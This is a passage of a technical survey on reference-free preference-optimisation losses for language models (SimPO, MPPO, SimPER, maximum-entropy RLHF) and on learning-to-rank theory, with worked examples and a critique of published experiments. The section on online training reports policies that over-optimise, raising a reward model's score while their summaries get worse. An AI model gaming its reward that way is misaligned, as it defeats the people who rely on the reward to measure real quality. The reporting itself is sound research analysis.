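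MPPO and SimPER largely lack the weight that DPO uses to shrink updates on well-separated pairs, but the factor p has a similar effect on each response separately. As a rejected response becomes improbable, the push against it fades. The drawback is that an improbable chosen response is pushed up only weakly, including when the rejected response is much more probable and the model is therefore most wrong. If the chosen response has p = 0.2 and the rejected one p = 0.6, MPPO pushes the rejected response down three times as hard as it pushes the chosen one up.

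Xiao and colleagues also defend SimPER's gradient by arguing, mistakenly, that under DPO and SimPO the push against the rejected response becomes infinite as its likelihood approaches zero. They write the DPO and SimPO gradients in terms of ∇p(y_l)/p(y_l), or the equivalent with the full likelihood, but ∇p(y_l) shrinks in proportion to p(y_l). The quotient is just ∇a(y_l), which has a fixed upper limit when the gradient is taken with respect to the scores the model gives each possible next token. SimPER does push less than SimPO on unlikely rejected responses, but for a different reason.

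A better account of when the chosen response loses probability comes from Gupta and colleagues. The two responses often share words, so a change to the model that makes the rejected one less likely can lower the chosen one too. They derive a condition under which this doesn't happen for a single pair. With g for the factor each method applies (1 for SimPO after dividing out β, p for MPPO), it becomes

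$$g\big(p(y_w)\big)\,\lVert\nabla a(y_w)\rVert^2\;\ge\;g\big(p(y_l)\big)\,\big\langle\nabla a(y_w),\nabla a(y_l)\big\rangle$$

The left side is the direct push on the chosen response, and the right side is the part of the push against the rejected response that also affects the chosen one. The condition is easier to meet for MPPO than for SimPO when the pair is in the right order, and harder when it is in the wrong order. A positive α has the opposite effect. The result covers one pair at a time, and Gupta and colleagues say the interaction of many examples is hard to analyse.

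They also show that the gradient vanishes for every pair as α goes to minus infinity. As α goes to plus infinity, it vanishes for correctly ordered pairs and generally explodes for incorrectly ordered ones. In their runs, a slightly positive α gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score, and performance fell faster on the negative side, where MPPO's reward lies. This is only indirect evidence against MPPO's reward, because the sweep used SimPO-style constants rather than MPPO's β = 1 and γ = 0.

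### Does it match how models write?

Meng and colleagues' main argument for average log-likelihood is that it avoids the mismatch they see between DPO's reward and generation. They describe this average as approximately the metric that guides generation, and note that it is a common way to rank candidates in beam search and options in multiple-choice tests.

The match is close for beam search, which keeps several partial responses and often compares finished ones by average log-likelihood. It is weaker for other ways of generating text. Sampling produces each response with a probability equal to its full likelihood, so in the example it would produce B 30 per cent of the time and A 25 per cent, although A has the higher average likelihood. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and doesn't compare whole responses.

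Ranking a pair correctly also doesn't ensure that the model will write the preferred response. The model chooses among all the responses it could write, most of which never appear in the data, so training can rank the pair correctly while probability moves to some third response. The argument from generation therefore gives a reason to care about the policy's own likelihoods, but not a reason to prefer the average to the sum. The case for the average rests mainly on length. Meng and colleagues report that without dividing by length, models wrote longer and worse responses.

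Liao and colleagues raise a separate objection, which applies to sums and averages alike. By Bayes' rule, the log-likelihood of a response splits into three parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(x\mid y)+\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_\theta(x)$$

The first part measures how well the response fits the prompt. The second measures how common the response is regardless of the prompt, and is high for stock phrases such as "That's a great question". The third is the same for every response. Raw likelihood therefore depends on how common a response is as well as how well it fits the prompt. A reference model removes most of the second part as long as the policy still resembles the reference, because the same phrases are common under both models.

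As evidence, they show that in a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, two base models gave preferred and rejected responses similar log-likelihoods. This shows that likelihood is a poor guide to quality before preference training, but preference training is supposed to change that. The objection matters more for what a model learns. Two responses to one prompt may differ mainly in how common they are, and a reference-free loss doesn't separate the effect of commonness on the score from the effect of relevance. Liao and colleagues keep SimPO's average log-likelihood as the reward and subtract the part due to commonness only when setting the target margin, γ, which is smaller for pairs that already differ clearly in relevance.

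### A uniform reference and maximum entropy

DPO's loss follows from the explicit goal of earning reward while staying close to the reference model. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* tries to give CPO's loss a similar basis by assuming a uniform reference, which gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms in DPO's loss then cancel, leaving the first term of CPO's loss.

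This approximation only works if the reference is uniform over whole responses. A model that gave every token the same probability would make a long response far less likely than a short one. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each extra token in one response would shift the log-ratio by almost 12, so the reference terms would not cancel. A reference that is uniform over whole responses gives a good answer and a random string the same probability, which makes it very different from the fine-tuned model that DPO normally uses. The approximation therefore removes most of what the reference contributed.

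Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, reach the same loss from another direction. They replace DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

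Here α is the size of the bonus and has nothing to do with AlphaPO's shape. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/α). Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x)$$

and, as in DPO, the term with Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses. The preference probability becomes σ(α log π(y₁|x) − α log π(y₂|x)).

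The agreement with CPO arises because the KL divergence from a uniform reference over N possible responses is log N minus the entropy. Because log N is constant, penalising that divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

The derivation produces a reward based on summed log-likelihood. SimPO's division by length and its target margin don't follow from it, and Çağatan and Akgün call them "post-hoc empirical modifications". The division by length is also hard to add to the derivation, because if α were divided by each response's length, the Z(x) term would differ between responses of different lengths and would no longer cancel. The derivation supports CPO's preference term better than it supports SimPO.

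MPPO has even less theoretical support. The family of rewards behind AlphaPO comes from earlier work on generalising DPO's KL penalty. According to Gupta and colleagues, the normalising constant in that work cancels only for α between 0 and 1, but MPPO's α is −1. AlphaPO also adds a length correction that was not part of the original derivation.

Xiao and colleagues justify SimPER differently. They argue that supervised fine-tuning spreads probability over all the chosen responses, including unusual ones, while SimPER approximately minimises the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) and so concentrates on the main group of good responses. To simplify the analysis, they leave out the averaging over length, which changes the loss a great deal. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has an average likelihood of 0.8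 but a full likelihood of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so a loss on full likelihoods would have almost no gradient. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about SimPER as people would train it.

### Maximum entropy in online training

Çağatan and Akgün also tested the entropy bonus directly. In their online experiments, the policy wrote new responses throughout training and a separate reward model scored them. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference summaries. The reward for each summary was the reward model's score plus an entropy bonus:

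$$r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

They divided by length here because the policy could otherwise increase the bonus just by writing more. They tried six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 and compared the runs with ordinary RLHF.

The main concern was over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps raising the reward model's score while its summaries get worse. RLHF with the KL penalty remained stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The runs with an entropy bonus did not:

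| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | over-optimised | stable at 10⁻⁷ and better than the SFT model |
| 2.8B | over-optimised | over-optimised at both 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9B | over-optimised | stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The entropy bonus did not explain the success of the stable 1B runs, since a run with β = 0 did about as well. The bonus tended to rise in runs that over-optimised and to fall in stable ones. According to Çağatan and Akgün, this is because the bonus grows when the policy makes its own responses less likely, and so rewards that change, whereas the KL penalty grows when the policy moves away from the reference model and pulls it back.

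Two further tests bear on that explanation. The first limited the size of each policy update much more tightly, but the 2.8B model still over-optimised, so large individual steps were probably not the cause. The second reversed the sign of the bonus, rewarding low entropy. The 1B model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with two of the six values of β, which suggests that the entropy term contributed to the failure at 1B. None of the values gave a stable improvement at 2.8B, so something else was wrong as well.

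Each setting had only one run, on one task and one family of models, so the middle-sized model may have been the least stable by chance. The gap between the entropy bonus and the KL penalty at 10⁻⁶ is more convincing because it appeared at every size.

These results don't carry over directly to SimPO, because it learns from a fixed set of responses and has no separate reward model to exploit. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stayed close to their starting point, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the models. Gupta and colleagues also found that SimPO and AlphaPO models moved little from the starting model.

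Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed target margin also helps, by standing in for the reference model's offset. In a DPO run with the 1B model, they found that this offset, the reference model's log-ratio between chosen and rejected responses, stayed within a narrow range. But they plotted batch averages, which vary far less than individual pairs, so the figures don't show that one constant would suit every pair.

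Their own offline runs point to the learning rate instead. When they trained the 1B model with SimPO on the same summarisation task at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, it over-optimised whatever the target margin, and larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO trained well, and a suitable margin improved the results.

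## Point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise losses, and what ranking theory predicts

DPO's log-ratio, average log-likelihood and average likelihood are all ways to score a response. Any of these scores can be used in any of the standard losses. Most of those losses come from search ranking, where a program learns to put the documents most relevant to a query first. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) set out the connection in *LiPO*, treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents.

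Here s_i is the policy's score for response i, and ψ_i is its label, a number between 0 and 1 from a person or a model. The four answers about stale bread, A to D, got marks of 9, 8, 5 and 2 out of ten, so their labels are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the policy scores them 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, which already puts them in the right order.

### The standard losses

Point-wise losses are ordinary regression and classification. Squared error uses the label as a target for the score itself, and cross-entropy first turns the score into a probability:

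$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm MSE}=\sum_i(\psi_i-s_i)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\rm CE}=-\sum_i\big(\psi_i\log\sigma(s_i)+(1-\psi_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big)$$

The squared error here is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.44. More than half of it comes from D because D's score is 0.5 below its label, even though the policy correctly ranks D last.

Pair-wise losses add up a penalty for every pair with different labels:

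$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm logistic}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\rm hinge}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\max\big(0,\,1-(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

Liu, Qin and colleagues credit the logistic form to RankNet (2005) and the hinge to RankSVM (2002), both search-ranking methods. Over the six pairs, the logistic loss is 2.49 and the hinge loss is 2.10. The pair A and D adds nothing to the hinge loss because A's score is more than 1 above D's.

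The main list-wise loss rests on the Plackett–Luce model, which *Plackett-Luce Model for Learning-to-Rank Task* (2019) traces to work on horse-race betting in 1975. The model builds a ranking from the top down. It picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to e^s. With s₍₁₎ for the score of the response that the labels rank first, s₍₂₎ for the second and so on, the negative log-likelihood of the observed ranking is

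$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm ListMLE}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{(j)}}}$$

In the example, A comes first with probability 0.43, B comes first among the remaining three with probability 0.46, and C beats D with probability 0.62. The whole order therefore has probability 0.12, compared with 0.04 if all 24 orders were equally likely, and the loss is 2.10. This loss is called ListMLE in search ranking and dates from 2008.

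Keeping only the first stage gives a loss that compares the best response with all the others at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm best}=-\log\frac{e^{s_{(1)}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_{(j)}}}$$

This loss is 0.85 in the example. It is a special case of the softmax loss in ListNet (2007), which can divide the target among several responses. If the target shares are proportional to the labels, A's share is 0.375 and B's is 0.333, so the loss is lowest when A's score is only 0.12 above B's. The policy scores A 0.5 above B, which is the right order but too large a gap to minimise the loss.

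LambdaLoss, the last of the standard forms, weights the pairs of the logistic loss unequally:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\left|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

Here G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1 grows with the label, and D_i = log₂(1 + rank) grows with the response's position in the list sorted by the policy's current scores. The sum of G_i/D_i over a list is its discounted cumulative gain, a common measure of search quality, and Δ_ij is how much that sum would change if the two responses swapped places. The weight is 0.41 for A and D but only 0.05 for A and B, which are nearly tied. Liu, Qin and colleagues class the formula as list-wise, although it looks pair-wise, because the ranks depend on the whole list.

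They developed their own method from LambdaLoss partly because ListMLE, like the unweighted pair-wise losses, ignores the size of the label differences. Papers don't use the terms point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise consistently. Gaikwad lists RankNet and RRHF as list-wise, although both compare two responses at a time.

### Adding a constant to every score

Adding 2 to all four scores leaves every difference between them the same.

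| Loss | Form | Original scores | Every score raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | point-wise | 0.44 | 12.44 |
| Cross-entropy | point-wise | 2.30 | 3.66 |
| Logistic, six pairs | pair-wise | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Hinge, six pairs | pair-wise | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| ListMLE | list-wise | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Best against the rest | list-wise | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LambdaLoss | list-wise | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Adding 2 to every score changes only the point-wise losses. The pair-wise losses depend only on score differences, which stay the same. In the two softmax-type losses, the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by e², which cancels. LambdaLoss also uses ranks, which the shift doesn't change.

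DPO relies on this invariance to cancel the unknown term β log Z(x). Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that the term also cancels at every stage of the Plackett–Luce product, so DPO extends to whole rankings without estimating Z(x).

In a point-wise loss the term stays, and the result depends on which label a score of 0 corresponds to. With DPO's reward, every score starts at 0. Squared error would raise all four scores, including D's, because even D's label of 0.2 is above 0. With cross-entropy, a score of 0 corresponds to a label of 0.5, so the loss would raise A's and B's scores, leave C's unchanged and lower D's. Subtracting the prompt's average label, 0.6, would give more sensible targets of 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, but each target would then depend on the other responses, so the loss would no longer be strictly point-wise.

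KTO's baseline is the same for a whole batch, so it can remove a shift common to all prompts but not one that affects a single prompt. Average likelihood has a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but a good answer to an arithmetic question and a good poem can still have very different average likelihoods.

A loss that depends only on score differences is also invariant only to uniform shifts in the score it uses. If training halves the average likelihood of every response, each average log-likelihood falls by 0.69, so SimPO's margins stay the same, but MPPO's margins halve because it scores responses by the average likelihood itself.

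Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a shift-invariant loss, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores sum to zero. During training, the total upward push on some responses therefore equals the total downward push on others. The loss determines how far apart the scores should be but not their overall level, so all K responses can become less likely while the loss improves.

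### How the losses are related

With two responses, the second stage of Plackett–Luce has only one candidate and therefore has probability 1. What remains is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model. ListMLE on a list of two is therefore DPO if the score is DPO's log-ratio, SimPO without its target margin if the score is β times the average log-likelihood, and MPPO's single-pair loss if the score is the average likelihood.

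For longer lists, the best-against-the-rest loss is never larger than the sum of the separate logistic losses between the best response and each of the others. To see this, let u_j = e^(s_j − s₍₁₎) for each rejected response j. The first loss is log(1 + Σu_j), and the second is the logarithm of a product:

$$\sum_j\log(1+u_j)=\log\prod_j(1+u_j)=\log\Big(1+\sum_j u_j+\text{products of two or more }u_j\Big)$$

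The extra products are all positive, so the sum of pair losses is larger than the softmax loss whenever there are at least two rejected responses. The softmax loss also can't fall below the largest single pair loss, because Σu_j is at least as large as its largest term. In the example, the hardest pair's loss is 0.47, the softmax loss is 0.85 and the three pair losses sum to 1.09. ListMLE is a sum of softmax losses, one per stage, so by the same argument it never exceeds the logistic loss summed over all pairs (2.10 against 2.49 here).

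The size of a loss doesn't matter in itself, but the gradients differ too. The softmax loss pushes each rejected response down in proportion to e^s, so most of the push goes to the rejected response with the highest score. The push in a separate pair loss can't exceed 1, however badly the policy has ordered the pair. If B scores 4 above A and C scores 1 above A, the softmax loss pushes B down 20 times as hard as C, while the pair losses push it only 1.3 times as hard.

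That concentration is useful if the labels are right, since B is then the policy's worst mistake. But if a judge wrongly picked B as the best answer in the original example, A becomes the hardest rejected response, and the softmax loss pushes A down more than it pushes down C and D combined.

### Whole rankings or separate pairs

Statisticians have studied the closely related question of how well one can recover the true rewards from rankings. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two procedures for fitting a reward model to rankings of K responses. One maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the full ranking, as ListMLE does. The other splits the ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits Bradley–Terry as if the pairs were independent.

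Both procedures converge to the true reward as the number of ranked lists, n, grows, if rankings follow Plackett–Luce and the true reward is a linear function of d known features, such as the last-layer outputs of a fixed language model.

Splitting a ranking into pairs works even though the pairs are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third comparison adds no information. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives the Bradley–Terry formula as the exact probability that one item beats another under Plackett–Luce, whatever else is in the list. Each pair loss therefore has an average gradient of zero at the true rewards, and so does their sum, because averages add up whether or not the terms are independent. Ignoring the dependence makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

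When the number of samples n is large, the full-ranking estimate has the smaller variance. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with three features, lists of 4 and 9 items, and 10 to 500 samples, it also had the lower error, and its advantage was larger for lists of 9. Their finite-sample bounds instead favour splitting rankings into pairs, because the bound for full rankings grows with K², where K is the list length, and the bound for split pairs does not. They think the full-ranking bound is loose, so it is weak evidence for splitting.

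The advantage of full rankings is simple to calculate if all K responses are equally good and their features vary independently. Each stage of Plackett–Luce with m responses left then contributes information in proportion to 1 − 1/m, so a full ranking contributes K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). Using all pairs with equal weight, and allowing for their dependence, gives 3K(K − 1)/(4(K + 1)). The table divides both quantities by the information in a single comparison of two responses.

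| List size K | Full ranking | All pairs, equal weight | K/2 disjoint pairs | Best response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 8 | 1.9 |

Splitting a ranking of four responses (K = 4) into all its pairs loses only about 6 per cent of the information, though the loss approaches 25 per cent for very long lists. Using only the best response loses far more. Using longer lists helps far more than switching from all pairs to ListMLE. Training on four responses takes about twice as much computation as training on two but, under these assumptions, provides 3.8 times as much information.

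These gains depend heavily on the model of how people rank. Under Plackett–Luce, a ranking of K responses contains K/2 (rounded down) independent comparisons, as in the table's third set of figures. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this property to reduce the number of queries needed for learning, but warns that the gain may be an artefact of the model. If a list contained several copies of the same two items, one person would be unlikely to rank each pair of copies independently.

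### Which pairs to keep

Rank-breaking, the practice of turning rankings into pairs, was studied before DPO. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that each user ranks a random set of items. It shows that estimating from full rankings, from all pairs or from random disjoint pairs gives an error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Such results ignore constant factors, so they don't contradict the differences in the table.

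Only some selections of pairs give a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the true rewards as the data grow without limit. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) identified which selections do so under Plackett–Luce in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*. As Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, a consistent estimator that compares the response at some position with one lower response must compare it with all the lower ones, and weight those comparisons equally.

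Xie and colleagues' simplest pair-wise version meets this condition on average, because it pairs the top response with another chosen at random. Pairing the best response with the worst, as Meng and colleagues did with generated responses, does not meet it. If the example's scores are the true rewards, A should beat D with odds of 3.7 to 1. In rankings with A and D at opposite ends, the odds that A is first are 10.9 to 1, because D rarely comes first and A rarely comes last. Training on those pairs would exaggerate the gap but keep the order. Since beta rescales all margins, the practical harm may be small.

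Khetan and Oh also explain most of what is lost when a ranking is split into pairs. A response near the top wins more pairs than one lower down, so equal weights give the early stages too much influence. They propose dividing the weight of each winner's pairs by the number of responses ranked below it. For four responses ranked A to D, the weights are 1/3 for each pair that A wins, 1/2 for each pair that B wins and 1 for C over D. In simulations with 1,024 items and lists of 128, where each ranking gave only the order of the top items, these weighted pairs did as well as maximum likelihood on the rankings themselves. The advantage of a list-wise loss under Plackett–Luce therefore comes largely from how it weights the pairs.

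The right selection of pairs also depends on the noise. Plackett–Luce is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to the true rewards and sorting the results. For a wider class of models, including one with normal noise, *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gives a condition under which using all pairs is the only consistent choice.

### From accurate rewards to a good policy

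Accurate reward estimates for the compared responses don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however much data there is. It can fail because the reward of a response that rarely appears in the comparisons can be badly overestimated. Lowering the estimates for poorly covered responses solves the problem in their example, which they see as a justification for penalties that keep a policy near its starting point. The failure also occurs with longer lists, so ranking more responses doesn't remove the need to lower those estimates.

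This is a reason for concern about reference-free methods, but it doesn't imply that they will fail. Their policies don't simply pick the response with the highest estimated reward, and a low learning rate may keep them close to the starting model. The assumption of a linear reward is also a poor fit for a language model whose own likelihoods are the reward and whose features all change during training.

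### Ties, noisy labels and model judges

Real labels often contain ties, as when two programs both pass every test or two answers both receive four stars. ListMLE needs a strict order, so ties have to be broken arbitrarily. With the example's scores, the loss is 2.10 for the order A, B, C, D and 2.36 for B, A, C, D. If A and B are equally good, choosing either order trains the model towards a preference that the data don't support.

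Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) address this in *Beyond Pairs*. They put tied responses in one group and compare each response only with those in strictly worse groups:

$$\ell_i=-s_i+\log\sum_{k\in\{i\}\cup W_i}e^{s_k}$$

where W_i is the set of responses worse than i. They average this over all responses that have something below them. If A and B are correct programs and C and D are wrong ones, the loss compares A with C and D, then B with C and D, and never A with B. With no ties, it is ListMLE divided by K − 1. With one response above a group of equals, it is the best-against-the-rest loss. Their scores use DPO's reference model, but the formula would accept reference-free ones.

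Leaving out tied pairs is sensible when the responses are equally good, but it can introduce bias when the labels are too coarse to show a real difference. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* describes this situation for star ratings, where the order within each group is unknown. If a judge reported only the top two of the four answers, the odds of A ranking above C would appear to be 2.7 to 1, when they are actually 2.2 to 1. An exact Plackett–Luce likelihood would add up the probabilities of every order that fits the groups, but the computation required increases quickly as the groups grow.

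Model judges pose a more basic problem for the theory. Plackett–Luce assumes independent errors, which average out over many comparisons. A judge that favours long answers makes the same error on every list, so more rankings from it give a better estimate of the judge's preferences, but not of what people want. Plackett–Luce also relies on Luce's choice axiom, which *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) says requires that other options don't affect the choice between two. GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses four at a time, so a very poor answer could have made a mediocre one look better.

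Wu and colleagues deal with unreliable rankings by changing the loss. They imagine an adversary who can move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking σ* to any other ranking of the same responses. The worst-case loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm robust}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\rm ListMLE}(\sigma^*)+\rho\max_\sigma\mathcal{L}_{\rm ListMLE}(\sigma)$$

Sorting the responses from lowest to highest score gives the order with the maximum loss, so there is no need to check all K! orders. The loss for an order is minus the sum of all scores, which is the same for every order, plus the logarithm, at each stage, of the sum of e^s over the responses still in the list. Those sums are all as large as possible when the lowest-scoring responses leave first. The worst order in the example is therefore D, C, B, A, with a loss of 4.64. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 2.10 + 0.1 × 4.64 =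 2.36.

The correction discourages overconfidence. For a single pair, the ListMLE loss always falls as the margin grows, but the robust loss with ρ = 0.1 is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, where the policy's implied confidence in the label is 90 per cent. The choice of ρ matters because the adversary's ranking depends on the policy's scores, not on the judge's mistakes. A judge's consistent preference for long answers would still affect the result.

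Wu and colleagues prove that training on a fixed dataset approaches the lowest possible robust loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training steps. The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters before normalisation. When the policy generates its own lists, the problem is no longer convex, and they prove only that training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. In their offline experiments with DPO-style scores, the correction largely preserved performance with clean labels and helped most when the top of the ranking was severely corrupted.

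## One experiment that tried all three forms without a reference model

Ranking theory favours losses that use the whole order of a list, provided that judges rank answers as the Plackett–Luce model assumes. Xie and colleagues compared point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise losses in their MPPO paper (COLING 2025). All eight losses use average likelihood as the score, and none needs a reference model. They concluded that pair-wise training works best, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline scores, because losses with almost the same gradient got very different results.

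### Model, data and tuning

Xie and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat-200k, a collection of example conversations. Meng and colleagues had released these weights, so both groups began preference training from the same model. Xie and colleagues then trained it on UltraFeedback. For the point-wise losses, they divided GPT-4's marks by ten to get labels from 0.1 to 1.

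Their losses have no β and no target margin, so they adjusted only the learning rate. They don't report the learning rate used for each loss or how they chose it.

They tested the models on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, with the 0409 version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge. They did not use AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, and did not report how long their models' answers were.

### The eight losses

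The two point-wise losses treat each answer separately. With s for the answer's label and p for its average likelihood, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Point-CE}}=-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Point-MSE}}=(s-p)^2$$

The published formula for Point-MSE has a minus sign in front of the square. This must be a mistake, since minimising the formula as published would drive the likelihood away from the label.

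For the other losses, p₁ to p₄ are the average likelihoods of the four answers to a prompt, ordered from the highest-marked answer to the lowest. Pair-Single is the MPPO loss for one pair, −log σ(p₁ − pₗ), where pₗ is the average likelihood of one of the other three answers, chosen at random.

Pair-MNS and Pair-MNM compare the best answer with all three of the others. Pair-MNS puts each comparison in its own sigmoid and adds up the losses. Pair-MNM adds up the differences first and puts the total in a single sigmoid:

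$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair-MNS}}=-\sum_{i=2}^{4}\log\sigma(p_1-p_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair-MNM}}=-\log\sigma(3p_1-p_2-p_3-p_4)$$

The last letter stands for "separate" or "merge", and N is the number of rejected answers. Xie and colleagues present Pair-MNM as MPPO itself.

Pair-MCS and Pair-MCM do the same with all six pairs of answers, where C stands for "combination":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair-MCS}}=-\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(p_i-p_j),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair-MCM}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i<j}(p_i-p_j)\Big)$$

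Xie and colleagues describe the pair-wise objectives as comparing two answers drawn at random, as OpenAI did when training reward models, but their formulas sum over all pairs of answers.

The list-wise loss, List-MLE, is the Plackett–Luce loss on the full order, with p₁ to p₄ as the scores.

### The scores

| Method | Form | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | starting model | 4.62 | 3.3 |
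| DPO | pair-wise, with reference | 5.93 | 15.9 |
| KTO | point-wise, with reference | 5.87 | 12.8 |
| ORPO | pair-wise | 5.49 | 10.7 |
| SimPO | pair-wise | 5.97 | **23.4** |
| Point-CE | point-wise | 4.38 | 12.8 |
| Point-MSE | point-wise | 4.43 | 13.1 |
| Pair-Single | pair-wise | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Pair-MNS | pair-wise | 5.84 | 5.1 |
| Pair-MNM | pair-wise | **6.16** | 21.6 |
| Pair-MCS | pair-wise | 5.72 | 14.6 |
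| Pair-MCM | pair-wise | 5.77 | 7.8 |
| List-MLE | list-wise | 5.87 | 5.4 |

Pair-MNM came first on MT-Bench and second to SimPO on Arena-Hard. But the five pair-wise losses scored from 5.1 to 21.6 on Arena-Hard, which is almost the whole range of scores and includes List-MLE's 5.4 and both point-wise scores. The claim that pair-wise training did best on both benchmarks therefore holds for Pair-MNM and Pair-Single, but not for pair-wise losses in general. The pair-wise form also had more chances to produce a high score, since there was only one list-wise loss.

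The two benchmarks also rank most of the losses differently. Pair-MNM and Pair-Single are the top two of the eight on both, but among the other six, a higher MT-Bench score tends to go with a lower Arena-Hard score (rank correlation about −0.7).

### Xie and colleagues' explanations

Xie and colleagues attribute the weak point-wise results to the labels. Most GPT-4 marks are fairly high, so training raised the likelihood of all four answers, and the gap between the best answer and the poor ones shrank. They add that GPT-4's marks are partly random, and that likelihood only correlates with quality, so using a mark as an exact target may not work well.

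They explain List-MLE's results by saying that an order is "weak preference information", because the loss focuses on ranking and doesn't strongly reflect how much better one answer is than another. They also take its good MT-Bench score and poor Arena-Hard score as signs that the method is unstable and that Arena-Hard is harder.

They explain the differences among the pair-wise losses with three claims:

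- Pair-MNM beats Pair-Single because it uses all the rejected answers, which widens the gap between the best answer and each of the others.
- Pair-MNM beats Pair-MNS because it considers the rejected answers together. They report that average likelihoods were about 0.05 higher with Pair-MNM during training, and infer that it finds a better decision boundary.
- Pair-MNM beats Pair-MCM because one best answer is enough. Pair-MCM suppresses low-scoring answers more than high-scoring ones, which sometimes raises the likelihood of answers that should fall.

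### How each loss treats the four answers

The table below uses the formulas for a check that Xie and colleagues didn't make. It gives the relative push on each answer when all four have an average likelihood of 0.25, scaled so that the push on the best answer is +3. The point-wise row uses the stale-bread answers, with marks of 9, 8, 5 and 2.

| Losses | Best | Second | Third | Worst | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
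|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-Single (on average), Pair-MNS, Pair-MNM | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5.96, 5.84, 6.16 | 19.1, 5.1, 21.6 |
| Pair-MCS, Pair-MCM | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 5.72, 5.77 | 14.6, 7.8 |
| List-MLE | +3 | +1.7 | −0.3 | −4.3 | 5.87 | 5.4 |
| Point-CE, Point-MSE | +3 | +2.5 | +1.2 | −0.2 | 4.38, 4.43 | 12.8, 13.1 |

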